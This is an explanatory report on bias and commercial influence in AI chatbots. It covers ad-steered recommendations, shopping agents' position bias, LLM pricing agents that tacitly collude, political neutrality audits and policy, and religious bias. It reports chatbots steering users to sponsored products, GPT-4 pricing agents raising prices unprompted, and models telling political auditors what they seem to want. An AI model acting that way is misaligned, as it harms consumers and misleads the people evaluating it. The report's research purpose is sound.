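In the book experiment, the share of participants choosing a sponsored book was 5.7 percentage points lower with the warning and labels, but the difference could be due to chance. The comparison is also slightly imprecise because the team ran the labelled version about two weeks after the unlabelled one. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people registered the label but didn't treat the chatbot's praise as advertising. The team had also asked participants not to look the books up elsewhere, so even those who distrusted the descriptions had little other information.

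Disclosure worked better in a political setting. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) describes an experiment in which about 1,500 people discussed public policies with a persuasive chatbot. Telling people that the chatbot intended to persuade them made it less persuasive, although about a fifth of those told couldn't recall the message afterwards. Disclosure may help less with purchases because a shopper with a broken washing machine still has to buy something, while someone who doubts a political argument can keep her old opinion.

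Shoppers may get better recommendations by changing what they ask for. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) builds on an earlier test of 23 models, most of which recommended a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much as the alternative when given instructions that gently favoured the sponsor. The new tests added a short user request, such as asking for a table of the options. The most effective request cut sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 on average across ten open models and eliminated them in two OpenAI models. But shoppers have to know to ask, and a table can't include a cheaper flight that the operator has hidden from the model.

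### How advertising works in ChatGPT and Google

OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026. By late August, the ads were generating revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reports that more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns by October. Only adults on the free plan and the cheapest paid plan see the ads.

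OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* explains that the ads run on separate systems from the model that writes the answers. Osmundson (2026), in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*, describes how a language model infers what the user wants over several turns before an auction takes place. OpenAI ranks the eligible ads by several factors, including relevance and how much advertisers bid. The winning ad appears below the answer with a label. If personalisation is on, the system can also use the user's past chats and ChatGPT's memory of them.

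OpenAI promises that ads won't influence answers and that advertisers will never see people's conversations. It also promises not to place ads near conversations about health or politics, and not to design the service to maximise the time people spend on it. If it keeps these promises, its ads should work more like the neutral listings in the book experiment, which had little effect, than like the chatbot that argued for sponsored books.

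The promise about answers is hard to verify. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) reported in March that ads had not affected its measures of consumer trust. But people who can't detect steering won't lose trust because of it, so this is weak evidence about whether answers have changed. A better check would be to ask shopping questions repeatedly from accounts with and without ads, using the same method that could expose a political slant. This would still miss a bias that affected both kinds of account.

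Google also places ads in AI Mode, its conversational search. *Google AI Mode is getting more ads* (Sood, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Google announced ads in ten more countries and sponsored results after follow-up questions in the United States, and promised clear labels. *Google Ads tests new Direct Offer asset for AI Mode promotions* (Adegbola, 2026) describes special offers that Google shows in AI Mode to people who seem ready to buy.

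Ad labels may not always be clear. In one test, Google appeared to mix paid and ordinary products in the same results, under a line that could read "Sponsored" or "All products". Schwartz, who covers search engines professionally, couldn't tell from screenshots whether the products under "All products" were paid for (*Google AI Mode Testing Blending All Products With Sponsored Products*, 2026). *Google AI Mode gains local retailer ads after Search growth slows* (Rijo, 2026) reports four sponsored placements in a single answer. As growth slows, a company has more reason to add ads or make them harder to distinguish from answers. Salvi and colleagues note that AI companies had earlier called chat advertising "uniquely unsettling" and a "last resort".

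### What a small tilt can cost

An operator doesn't need to move 40% of its customers to make a lot of money from them. Suppose 20 million people each make 40 purchases a year on an assistant's advice. The operator tilts the recommendations slightly, so that 3% of those purchases go to a product that costs $8 more and is no better. The average customer loses:

**40 purchases × 3% × $8 = $9.60 a year**

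Across 20 million people, that comes to $192 million. Each person makes only about one tilted purchase a year and has no reason to suspect it.

Researchers could easily miss it too. Each group in the book experiment had about 400 people, enough to reliably detect a shift of around ten percentage points. Detecting a rise from 20% to 23% would take roughly 3,000 people per group, a much bigger experiment than usual. An operator with millions of customers can measure an effect that small in its own sales records.

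The $192 million is a loss compared with using an untilted assistant. If the assistant saves the average customer $30 a year by finding better prices, she is still about $20 better off than without it. Advertising may also pay for a free service that she couldn't otherwise afford. These benefits are real, but the operator can provide them without hiding the tilt.

### Agents that buy and bargain

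An AI agent that buys on someone's behalf can be biased even when no one has paid to influence it. In the simulated market of *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), agents shopping for customers among competing businesses accepted the first offer they received 60–100% of the time, depending on the model and setting, and almost never accepted the third. In some conditions, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always accepted the first offer without waiting to compare it with another. A business in such a market would gain more from answering quickly than from lowering its price.

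The order of a list can also affect which product an AI agent chooses. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) reports that a shopping agent chose the first-listed option in 56.3% of 14,976 trials. Taking the first of two identical products costs the buyer nothing, but the platform controls the order and could sell the top place to the seller of a worse or more expensive product.

Researchers disagree about how easily price and quality can overcome this bias. In *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026), a simulated agent scores each product by this formula:

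**score = 0.15 × quality − 0.30 × price + bias**

In the simulation, a top position adds 1.30 to a product's score, while differences in quality and price typically change it by about 0.15, so position nearly always outweighs them. As *Institutional AI* (2026) summarises the result, platforms and sellers can then separately learn to exploit the agent and harm the consumer without any agreement. But the simulation assumes the strength of this position bias, using estimates from earlier research. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) tested actual models and found strong position effects, though the agents also responded to prices and customer ratings. Different models favoured different positions and products, so widespread use of one model could change which brands sell.

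People can also lose money when their AI agent bargains less well than the other side's. Suppose a buyer will pay up to $300 for a used bicycle and the seller will accept $200. If both have equally good agents, they might settle at $250. If the seller's agent bargains better and gets $280, the buyer pays $30 more but is still under her limit, so she may think she got a good deal. A shop can afford a stronger model than the one a customer gets on a free plan, so these losses could fall mostly on people with less money.

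### Pricing agents that keep prices high

Sellers can also let AI set their prices. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) reports that Delta and Virgin Atlantic have adopted generative AI pricing tools. When AI sets a high price, every buyer pays it, including people who have never used a chatbot.

Sellers can keep prices high without talking to each other. Suppose two shops sell the same headphones, and each earns $100 a day while both charge a high price. If one undercuts the other, it earns $150 on the first day, but then the rival cuts its price too and each earns $60 a day. The first shop gains $50 once and loses $40 on every later day, so by the third day it is worse off. Economists call it tacit collusion when sellers keep prices high because each expects the other to retaliate against a price cut.

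Fish and colleagues tested whether language models would do this without being told to. They had two GPT-4 agents set prices for competing products over 300 rounds. They told each agent to maximise long-run profit and, after every round, showed it both prices and its own sales and profit. They didn't tell either agent to cooperate with its competitor or avoid a price war, and the agents could communicate only through their prices.

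Prices settled well above the competitive level. When the instructions stressed long-run profit, total profits came close to what a single company owning both firms could earn. When the instructions mentioned that charging less than a competitor usually sells more, prices were lower but still above the competitive level. A manager could therefore raise prices with an innocent-looking change to the wording. Results with GPT-5.2 were similar.

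To find out why, the researchers read the plans that the agents wrote for themselves between rounds. Many of the plans that mentioned price wars warned against starting one. They then rewound the simulation, replaced an agent's plan with one of these warnings and resumed the simulation. Prices rose substantially, which is good evidence that the warnings affected the agents' decisions.

Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, argue that these results depend on the sellers being very similar. They used agents based on the open model DeepSeek-R1 and varied the market:

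| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two agents focused on long-run profit | 22% |
| One focused on long-run profit, one on short-run profit | 10% |
| One with more data on its competitor's prices than the other | 7% |
| A larger and a smaller model | 21% |
| Three agents focused on long-run profit | 36% |
| Five agents focused on long-run profit | 3% |

This is reassuring because real markets often have more than five sellers, with different goals and data. But many local markets have only two or three, and sellers that all buy the same pricing software become more alike. Keppo and colleagues cite field research in which pricing algorithms raised profit margins only when every local competitor used one. That research was not about language models, and there is no public data yet on how much these agents raise prices in practice.

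US antitrust law forbids competitors to agree on prices, but it generally lets each of them charge a high price independently. Two agents that arrive at high prices without an agreement may therefore break no law. Sharing data that can help competitors coordinate is riskier, and the Justice Department targeted it in its case against RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. Companies can't simply blame the software either. "'The model did it' is not compliance," said Daniel Glad, a senior Justice Department official quoted by Fish and colleagues.

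A company could reduce the risk of collusion by testing its pricing agent against copies of itself before using it. Telling the agent not to collude may also help, since Keppo and colleagues found that this instruction affected the prices set by agents based on GPT-5 mini. But regulators would have trouble policing instructions if a harmless-looking sentence about long-run profit can push prices up.

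### Job loss from correct answers

A call-centre worker can lose her job because a chatbot answers customers correctly, without anyone receiving bad advice or paying too much. Making the chatbot more accurate could put more people out of work. Retraining or unemployment pay might help her, but a warning label on the chatbot wouldn't.

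## What political neutrality means and how it is measured

A politically neutral chatbot favours no political side. But people use "neutral" for at least six standards, and an answer that meets one can fail another. The table applies each standard to a contested question and to a factual question whose answers people associate with political parties.

| Standard | Should the state abolish the death penalty? | Are humans the main cause of recent global warming? |
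|---|---|---|
| Refusing to take sides | Gives no opinion | Gives no answer, although scientists have one |
| Even-handedness | Helps supporters and opponents equally well | Helps people who deny it as well as people who accept it |
| Balance of space | Gives each side the same number of words | Gives half the answer to a view that very few climate scientists hold |
| Matching expert consensus | Reports evidence on narrower points, such as deterrence | Yes |
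| Matching public opinion | Reflects the split in the polls, which varies by country | Expresses as much doubt as the public does |
| Seeming unbiased to users of every party | Uses wording that both sides accept | May be impossible if some users hear "yes" as partisan |

On the death penalty, a chatbot can meet most of these standards at once by presenting the main arguments fairly and giving no verdict. On global warming, it has to choose between them. Climate scientists overwhelmingly agree that humans are causing it, so a chatbot that declines to answer or gives both sides equal weight misinforms the user. Many political questions combine both kinds of issue. Someone who asks whether her country should tax carbon needs a firm answer on what causes warming and a balanced one on whether the tax is worth its cost.

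It is easy to measure how closely a model matches public opinion, but a close match is an odd goal. Stanford HAI's *Assessing Political Bias in Language Models* describes a test that compared nine models' answers to nearly 1,500 survey questions with those of the American public and 60 groups within it. Suppose 55% of people support the death penalty. A model that argues for it 55% of the time and against it otherwise would match the public exactly but give every user a one-sided answer.

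### The argument that neutrality is impossible

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, argue that no AI system can be fully neutral. Their philosophical argument is that every response takes some position. Moderation is itself a political position, and silence favours whichever side is already stronger. Even a policy of respecting all views rests on values such as tolerance and civility, which not everyone shares. They also argue that nobody could confirm that a system was neutral, because nobody can foresee all the consequences of its answers or be certain of its makers' intentions.

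The people who write a model's training text and rate its answers have political leanings, and these affect how the model responds. A model also draws its words partly at random, so it could be neutral on average and still give a particular user a slanted answer.

Fisher and colleagues take from the philosopher Joseph Raz the idea that neutrality comes in degrees, and they propose eight ways to approximate it. The first four apply to a single answer, the next three to a whole system, and the last to all the systems on the market.

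| Technique | What happens | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The model declines to answer | Users may lose information they need, such as what their rights are |
| Avoidance | The model gives related facts but no direct answer | The facts it picks can imply a view |
| Reasonable pluralism | The model presents every reasonable view | Somebody has to decide which views are reasonable |
| Output transparency | The model labels a slanted answer as slanted | The answer can still influence people |
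| Uniform neutrality | Everyone gets the same answer | The model can't adapt to what a user needs |
| Reflective neutrality | The model mirrors each user's politics | It reinforces what people already believe |
| System transparency | The developer publishes the model's known biases | People who know about a bias can still be swayed by it |
| Neutrality through diversity | Users choose among models with different slants | Few people will compare several models |

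Under reflective neutrality, a chatbot tells both Democrats and Republicans that their own party is right, which is sycophantic and hardly neutral. Reflective neutrality also contradicts uniform neutrality, so a developer can't use both for the same question.

To see which techniques models already used, the researchers put political questions to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek's R1 and Llama 3.3. When asked for political opinions, GPT-4o presented several views 99.3% of the time, while R1 took a side in about 21% of its answers. The researchers also turned articles of the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights into questions and wanted a plain answer to each, but Claude presented several viewpoints 68.8% of the time and avoided the question another 16.7% of the time. GPT-4o graded the answers, including its own, and when humans checked a small sample, agreement was 75%.

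All these models are now old, but the test still illustrates the argument. Before scoring anything, Fisher and colleagues had to decide that universal rights are settled and that the statements in a political questionnaire are not. They acknowledge that these choices are subjective.

### The case for a workable standard

The impossibility argument holds for perfect neutrality, but few people expect that of a chatbot. An election official who refuses to tell anyone how to vote may in effect help the better-known candidate. Hardly anyone would call the official partisan, because we usually judge neutrality by how people behave rather than by who benefits. Fisher and colleagues similarly concede that a person can justify a policy without assuming that one way of life is better than another, provided that everyone accepts a few values such as tolerance.

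The point about moderation is also limited, because it rules out only answering every question with the midpoint between two parties. A chatbot can instead explain what each side believes and why, though it still has to choose which sides to include.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) acknowledges that political bias has no agreed definition, but argues that developers and their customers would still benefit from a shared way of measuring it. The company's own standard is roughly that a model should give opposing sides the same quality of help. If the model writes three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other, people in both parties can see that something is wrong without settling any philosophical question.

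Measuring whether a model helps both sides equally is enough to compare two models, or to notice that a new version is worse than the last, but not to certify a model as neutral. Somebody still has to choose the topics and decide which questions have two legitimate sides. Without that second decision, a standard of equal help would require equally good essays for and against the existence of human-caused warming.

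### Why questionnaires mislead

Early tests gave models questionnaires designed for people. The best known is the Political Compass Test. It has 62 statements and places respondents on two scales, from left to right on economics and from libertarian to authoritarian on social matters (*Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models*, 2025). Leading models usually score on the left.

Users rarely ask a chatbot to choose from a survey's fixed answers. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, found that most studies using the Political Compass Test had forced models to pick one of its options. Models gave substantively different answers when they were not forced to choose. Their answers also varied with how the researchers forced the choice and worded the statement, and changed again when models could reply in their own words.

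Suppose a model normally answers a question about the death penalty by explaining both sides. If a researcher allows it to answer only "agree" or "disagree", it has to pick one, and a small change of wording may change its answer. The questionnaire then records an opinion that the model would not normally express to a user.

Defenders of the test reply that models lean the same way on many different questionnaires, which wouldn't happen if their answers were random. But in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) offer another explanation for part of that consistency. They found that models adapt their answers to the kind of person who seems to be asking. If political questionnaires look like the work of left-leaning academics, a sycophantic model will lean left on all of them, however it answers other people.

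### OpenAI's test of loaded questions

Companies have since moved to questions people might really ask. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 questions, with five versions for each of 100 topics. One version is neutral, two lean gently left or right, and two are emotionally charged. For border policy, the charged versions include a complaint about "racist border militarization" and a claim that "our country is being invaded".

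A model, GPT-5 thinking, graded each answer for five kinds of bias:

| Kind of bias | What the grader looked for |
|---|---|
| User invalidation | Dismissing the user's viewpoint, for example by putting their words in scare quotes |
| User escalation | Repeating and amplifying the user's political stance |
| Personal political expression | Presenting a political opinion as the model's own |
| Asymmetric coverage | Stressing one side where several are legitimate and the user didn't ask for just one |
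| Political refusals | Declining a political question without a valid reason |

Under this definition, an unjustified refusal counts as bias, so a model cannot be neutral just by staying silent. Agreeing with the user is also a fault, so Fisher and colleagues' reflective neutrality would not meet the definition.

Scores run from 0 to 1, where 1 is the most biased. The worst scores for the older models o3 and GPT-4o were 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. The models showed little bias on neutral or slightly slanted questions and more on charged ones. Charged left-wing questions increased bias more than charged right-wing ones. A score of zero may not be achievable, because even the answers OpenAI wrote as examples of objectivity scored above zero.

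OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT's responses show signs of political bias. That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because most responses are about recipes, code and homework. If 1% of responses concern politics, the share of political responses with signs of bias could be as high as:

**0.01% ÷ 1% = 1%**

That would still be low, but a hundred times higher than the headline number. The test also left out answers based on web searches, where the choice of sources can add further slant.

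### Anthropic's paired requests

Anthropic's test gave a model two requests on the same topic from opposite sides, such as an essay arguing for the Democrats' health policy and another arguing for the Republicans'. It used 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, with tasks ranging from persuasive essays to funny stories. The grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, checked whether the two answers were equally deep, engaged and well supported, whether they acknowledged the other side, and whether the model refused.

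On the first measure, even-handedness, the scores were 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 95% for Claude Opus 4.1, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4. The differences among the top four are too small to matter. Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views most often, in 46% of its answers, and Llama 4 refused most often, 9% of the time.

Both companies graded their own products with their own models, which is a conflict of interest. Anthropic did more to check whether this biased the grades. On individual pairs, GPT-5 agreed with Claude's verdict on even-handedness 92% of the time, whereas human graders in a similar exercise agreed with each other 85% of the time. Claude also scored two competitors' models slightly higher than Anthropic's. But agreement between two AI graders doesn't show that their grades are accurate, because both may overlook the same slant. *IssueBench*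 found that models from different companies have very similar political biases.

The graders disagreed most about Llama 4. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. Such an answer could be a polite refusal of one side's request, which is the kind of bias the test is meant to detect.

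The comparison between companies was also uneven because Anthropic tested Claude, Grok and Llama with the standing instructions their developers give them, but tested GPT-5 and Gemini without any. Anthropic acknowledges that such instructions can noticeably change how even-handed a model is, so GPT-5's lower score might not reflect what ChatGPT users saw. The test covered single replies, mostly about American politics.

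### Asking users instead

Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall had 10,007 Americans compare pairs of answers from 24 AI models on 30 political topics. Participants made 180,126 assessments and didn't know which model had written which answer. The study's abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *New data on the political slant of AI models* (2025).

People who rated the models' answers saw nearly all the models as leaning left. Many Democrats agreed, so this wasn't just Republicans objecting to answers they disliked. Raters saw one widely used model as left-leaning on 24 of the 30 topics. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports that people found Google's Gemini models the most neutral and OpenAI's the most slanted. When the researchers instructed models to be neutral, the answers became more ambivalent, people rated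 them as less slanted, and Republicans became modestly more interested in using the models.

This approach avoids having a company judge its own model, but it measures only how biased answers seem. People could mistake an unwelcome fact for a slant. Westwood and colleagues doubt that this explains their results, because most of their topics involved trade-offs between values that facts can't settle. Such mistakes would be a serious weakness for questions such as what causes global warming. A developer that trained a model to seem unbiased to everyone might teach it to be vague about anything that one party disputes.

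### Independent tests in 2026

Several outside groups have tested newer models, with results that look contradictory at first. *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Schaul, 2026) reports a *Washington Post* test based on Westwood and colleagues' questions. The model behind ChatGPT gave only left-leaning arguments in nearly every answer, and only right-leaning arguments in one. Gemini offered both sides in more than 90% of its answers. Even Grok, which Elon Musk's company markets as an alternative to left-leaning models, used left-leaning arguments more often than right-leaning ones on average.

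*Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026), from Chalmers University of Technology, found much less slant. Before Sweden's parliamentary election, researchers gave six models 77 writing tasks on 107 political issues. They classified about 148,000 texts as for, against or neutral on each issue, then compared them with the parties' positions. The models favoured no single party and were mostly near the middle. GPT's texts were mostly neutral and balanced. Only Grok stood out, on migration, crime and gender.

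The two tests used different questions and different standards. The Swedish political center is well to the left of the American one on subjects such as healthcare, so the same text could count as moderate in Sweden and left-wing in the United States. Fisher and colleagues' claim that there is no neutral point on the political spectrum seems right here.

Results also depend on the type of task. Grok scored 96% for even-handedness in Anthropic's test but was the outlier in Sweden. The versions may have differed, but the two results could both be accurate. A model can write equally good essays for two sides when asked and still lean one way when a user lets it choose the arguments. A developer that reports only one of these measures can easily make its model look better than it is.

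Most audits also use blank accounts, while many users have months of conversations that the chatbot can draw on. The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) describes an attempt to measure the difference this makes. Just before the 2026 midterms, 160 ChatGPT users in five states asked the same election questions from their own accounts, twice with the memory feature on and twice with it off. AI models from Anthropic and OpenAI then rated each answer from −3 (favours the Democrats) to +3 (favours the Republicans), without being told which answers used memory.

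When ChatGPT's memory was on, its answers moved 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's own party. The judges found an outright recommendation in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. The slant seemed to come from what the answers emphasised.

Memory made an overall difference of only about a tenth of a point on the seven-point scale, and the analysis is preliminary, but it does show that ChatGPT fell slightly short of uniform neutrality. An average over all users could hide this, because a shift to the left for Democrats cancels out a shift to the right for Republicans.

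### Whether a slanted model changes political choices

A slant matters mainly if it affects what people think or do. *Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making*, a 2024 study by some of the same researchers as the impossibility paper, describes two experiments. Participants talked to a liberal, conservative or neutral model without knowing which. In the first experiment, they formed opinions on political topics they knew little about. In the second, they decided how to divide a public budget.

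Participants' opinions and budgets tended to move towards the model's side, even among those who supported the opposite party. Fisher and colleagues cite this work as evidence that a model can influence even people who know it is biased, which is a problem for any approach that relies on labels.

However, the researchers had deliberately slanted the models, as in the co-writing experiments, and people are easily swayed on a topic they have never thought about. The memory effect in ChatGPT was far smaller. In the eight-week field experiment described earlier, a chatbot with a hidden political instruction barely changed people's opinions.

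### The US order on "woke AI"

On 23 July 2025, President Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It covers language models that federal agencies buy, not those that companies sell to the public. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) quotes the order's two principles. Under "truth-seeking", models must answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. Under "ideological neutrality", they must be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that don't favour dogmas such as diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). Developers may not intentionally build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

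Supporters argue that a government shouldn't spend public money on tools that put an ideology ahead of accuracy. The order gives the example of an image generator that changed the race or sex of historical figures, including the Founding Fathers. Westwood and colleagues found that even many Democrats see a left-wing slant, which suggests that the concern isn't purely partisan.

The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) turned the order into purchasing rules that December. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to require compliance in their contracts for language models. They must get the seller to provide basic documents and a way to report biased outputs, and they may ask for more, such as the results of tests with paired political prompts. A seller that refuses to correct a violation can lose the contract.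 The rules expire after two years unless the office extends them.

The guidance was milder than the politics around it suggested. It repeats the ban on ideological dogmas but omits DEI, which David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, had described as the order's main target. Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* (2025) compared the guidance to the way the government treats any high-risk contract.

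Agencies have since adopted different rules. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, issued its own contract clause in autumn 2026, effective 19 October. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the agency removed most mentions of "unbiased AI principles" and the ban on partisan judgements. Contractors must instead make "reasonable efforts" to have their models prioritise accuracy and objectivity. The government can still test a model for "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend its use at any time. The Pentagon, by contrast, sent its buyers template contract language on 20 October for enforcing the original principles and reminded them that compliance is mandatory.

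Critics have called the rules both too weak and too dangerous. Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, supports the aim but objects that sellers can evaluate themselves and that agencies need to change existing contracts only where practicable. Her main example is Grok, which federal agencies kept using after it produced the "white genocide" claims mentioned earlier and Holocaust denial talking points. GSA's right to run its own tests would partly address her objection to self-evaluation if the agency used it.

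The opposite worry is that officials will use a vague rule to punish views they dislike. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, told Will that she didn't know what "unsolicited ideological content" means and feared that officials could declare almost anything ideological (Will's *‘Hallelujah’*, 2026). Hall, who helped measure the left-wing slant, writes in Free Systems' *AI’s Political Architecture* that the administration hasn't explained how to define or measure ideological bias, or how to avoid censorship.

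This second worry seems more serious. A rule against partisan judgements is not even-handed when its example of dogma is one side's programme. A company that wants federal contracts also has a reason to change its model for everyone, since maintaining a separate government version costs money. Agencies could reduce the risk by publishing their test questions and using the same ones for every seller, so that outsiders could check whether a model that failed was really slanted.

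### What China requires instead

China's rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require political conformity from services offered to the public. Providers must uphold "core socialist values" and prevent content that incites people to subvert state power or overthrow the socialist system. An even-handed answer about whether the Communist Party should share power could break the law.

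Chinese developers test for this too. Under a 2024 technical standard, TC260-003, a model should refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a second set on permitted subjects, such as China's political system and history. A developer therefore can't pass by making its model avoid politics altogether.

The American order bars the government's suppliers from building a political position into their models, whereas the Chinese rules require every AI service offered to the public to take a particular one. The difference would narrow if American officials began deciding case by case which views count as ideological. A general test of political slant may not reveal either kind of pressure. The Chinese model DeepSeek was among the five models that stayed near the middle in the Swedish study, which asked about matters such as schools and taxes. An auditor would need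 to ask it about Tiananmen Square or Taiwan to find out what its developer has to suppress.

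## What neutrality between religions requires

A chatbot can handle many political questions by stating the facts firmly and presenting the values on each side fairly. This works less well for religion. Evidence can settle some religious claims, such as how old the Earth is, but not whether God exists. Believers often accept a teaching because they trust a scripture, a council or a scholar whose authority outsiders may not recognise. Religious insults can also have worse consequences. A chatbot's joke that insults Muhammad would be legal in Canada, but a user who shared it in Pakistan could face the death penalty.

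ChatGPT receives about 70 million requests about religion a week, according to an OpenAI analysis described in The Christian Post's *ChatGPT gets 70M requests about religion weekly* (2026). About 45% concern Islam, 34% Christianity, 4% Hinduism, 2% Judaism and 1% Buddhism. The analysis gives no separate figures for smaller faiths. In *OpenAI's Religion Report But No Breakdown for Pagan Requests*, Tejeda y Moreno (2026) asks how OpenAI recognises a request about Pagan practice.

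### Four kinds of religious question

| Kind of question | Example | A reasonable answer |
|---|---|---|
| What a tradition teaches | What do Catholics believe happens to the bread at Mass? | "The Catholic Church teaches that it becomes the body of Christ." |
| What follows within a tradition | I'm a Sunni Muslim. If I touch my wife's hand, must I wash again before I pray? | "Shafi'i scholars say yes and Hanafi scholars say no. Which school do you follow?" |
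| How traditions compare | How do Jews and Christians differ over Jesus? | "Most Christians believe he was the Messiah and the Son of God. Judaism teaches that he was neither." |
| Whether a doctrine is true | Did Jesus rise from the dead? | "Christians believe he did, and most other people don't. I can set out the arguments on each side." |

A neutral answer is easy when a church publishes its doctrine and the user only wants to know what it is. It is harder in a tradition with no central authority, such as Hinduism. If a chatbot answers the question about washing with one school's ruling and doesn't name the school, it has made the choice for the user.

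Comparing religions is straightforward unless the user asks for a ranking. To decide which religion treats women best, a chatbot needs a standard, and one based on a secular idea of equal rights will produce a different ranking from one taken from scripture.

No answer about the resurrection will seem neutral to everyone. Some Christians think the historical evidence proves it, and some atheists think the evidence rules it out, so both may object to an answer that treats the matter as open. Refusing to answer would avoid the dispute, but a chatbot sometimes has to act. In October 2026, when a user asked Grok to remove the "fake gods" from an image of Jesus among other deities, Grok sent back an image of Jesus, according to RELEVANT's *Sam Altman Is ‘Very Uncomfortable’ With People Treating AI Like a Religion* (2026). Grok couldn't have done what the user asked without treating somebody's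 god as fake.

### From violent stereotypes to unequal decisions

Early research on religious bias looked for insulting stereotypes. *Persistent Anti-Muslim Bias in Large Language Models* (Abid, Farooqi and Zou, 2021) had GPT-3 finish sentences about people of different faiths. *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith* (Israelsen, Carty and colleagues, 2026) reports that 66% of the completions involved violence when the sentence mentioned Muslims, compared with 5–15% for other religious groups.

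Further training removed most, but not all, of GPT-3's association of Muslims with violence. *Debiased Large Language Models Still Associate Muslims with Uniquely Violent Acts* (Hemmatian and Varshney, 2022) found few violent completions in a later version of the model when prompts named a religion, but more when they used common Muslim names instead.

Models now sort loan applications and summarise refugee claims, where bias can harm someone's finances or safety even if the output contains nothing offensive. *MIRAGE* (Mohammad and Sheikh, 2026) tested six leading models with 1,200 prompts, some of which simulated such decisions. The models treated Muslim and non-Muslim cases with identical evidence differently by 9–22 percentage points. If a model flagged 10 of 100 non-Muslim applicants as risky, a gap that size would mean it flagged 19 to 32 of 100 Muslim applicants with the same files.

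Two common features of current systems made the bias worse. Models associated Muslims with violence 12–34% more when they reasoned in writing before answering than when they answered directly, and bias rose by 18–27% when they retrieved news about recent conflicts. Instructions that reduced bias in direct answers left most of the gap in decisions, so a deployer that checks only what its chatbot writes about Muslims could miss the more serious bias in its decisions.

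### Advice about changing religion

Israelsen and colleagues tested whether models treat conversions symmetrically. They simulated a user who had belonged to one religious group all their life and felt drawn to another, then swapped the two groups and asked again. With 14 groups, including atheists and agnostics, there are 14 × 13 = 182 such conversions. Twenty models answered each one, and GPT-5.4 rated the 3,640 answers from 1 (strongly discourages the change) to 7 (strongly encourages it). The team then calculated:

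**asymmetry = average across groups of |score for joining − score for leaving|**

A model can score zero whether it urges caution about every conversion or welcomes them all, but none of the 20 models scored zero. On average, they favoured Catholics, Bahá'ís and Sikhs most, and Jehovah's Witnesses, atheists and agnostics least. The odds that a model would encourage someone to leave were 58% higher for Jehovah's Witnesses than for Catholics. Anthropic's models tended to discourage conversions, while the others tended to encourage them. Grok 4.20, the most lopsided model, told one user that a persistent pull towards a new faith "may be what Christians call grace".

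An average across models can hide the slant that someone who uses only one chatbot encounters. The models' combined treatment of Buddhism looks balanced only because Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 strongly favoured it while Grok 4.20, GPT-5.4 and two Chinese models strongly disfavoured it.

Unequal treatment isn't necessarily unfair, as Israelsen and colleagues acknowledge. Some religions don't seek converts, and some are hard to leave. Claude Sonnet 4.6 warned a Jewish user that former Jehovah's Witnesses report serious psychological harm from leaving. If that is accurate, omitting the warning to treat religions alike would mislead the user. A fairer test would check whether the model gives the same warning about every group where leaving does similar harm, but the researchers didn't measure that harm.

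The experiment used a single opening message and blank accounts. Rewording the message didn't change the overall pattern, and in a check of 28 answers, 88% of GPT-5.4's ratings were within one point of human ratings. But nobody knows if such answers affect whether people convert.

An earlier test suggests that the language of the conversation doesn't always matter. *When Personalization Becomes Bias* (2026), which reviews research on religious bias, describes a 2024 study in which models simulated debates between a Christian, a Hindu, a Muslim and a Jew. The Christian won disproportionately often in Arabic and Russian as well as in English.

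### Whether a secular answer is neutral

If a user tells a chatbot that life feels meaningless, without asking about religion, the chatbot might suggest exercise, friends and a therapist. Many users would find that advice sensible and neutral, but a believer might wonder why it didn't mention a priest or an imam.

Researchers from four religious universities compared how often people expect religion to appear in answers to personal and ethical questions with how often AI models mention it. They surveyed 1,125 American adults and put 150 such questions to 27 models, according to Axios' *AI stumbles on questions of faith* (2026). The Economist's *Will chatbots supplant the advice of imams and priests* (2026) reports that respondents thought religious ideas were relevant in 45–59% of cases, but the models mentioned religion in only 5–16% of their answers. The Economist's own analysis found OpenAI's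 models more secular than survey respondents in any country.

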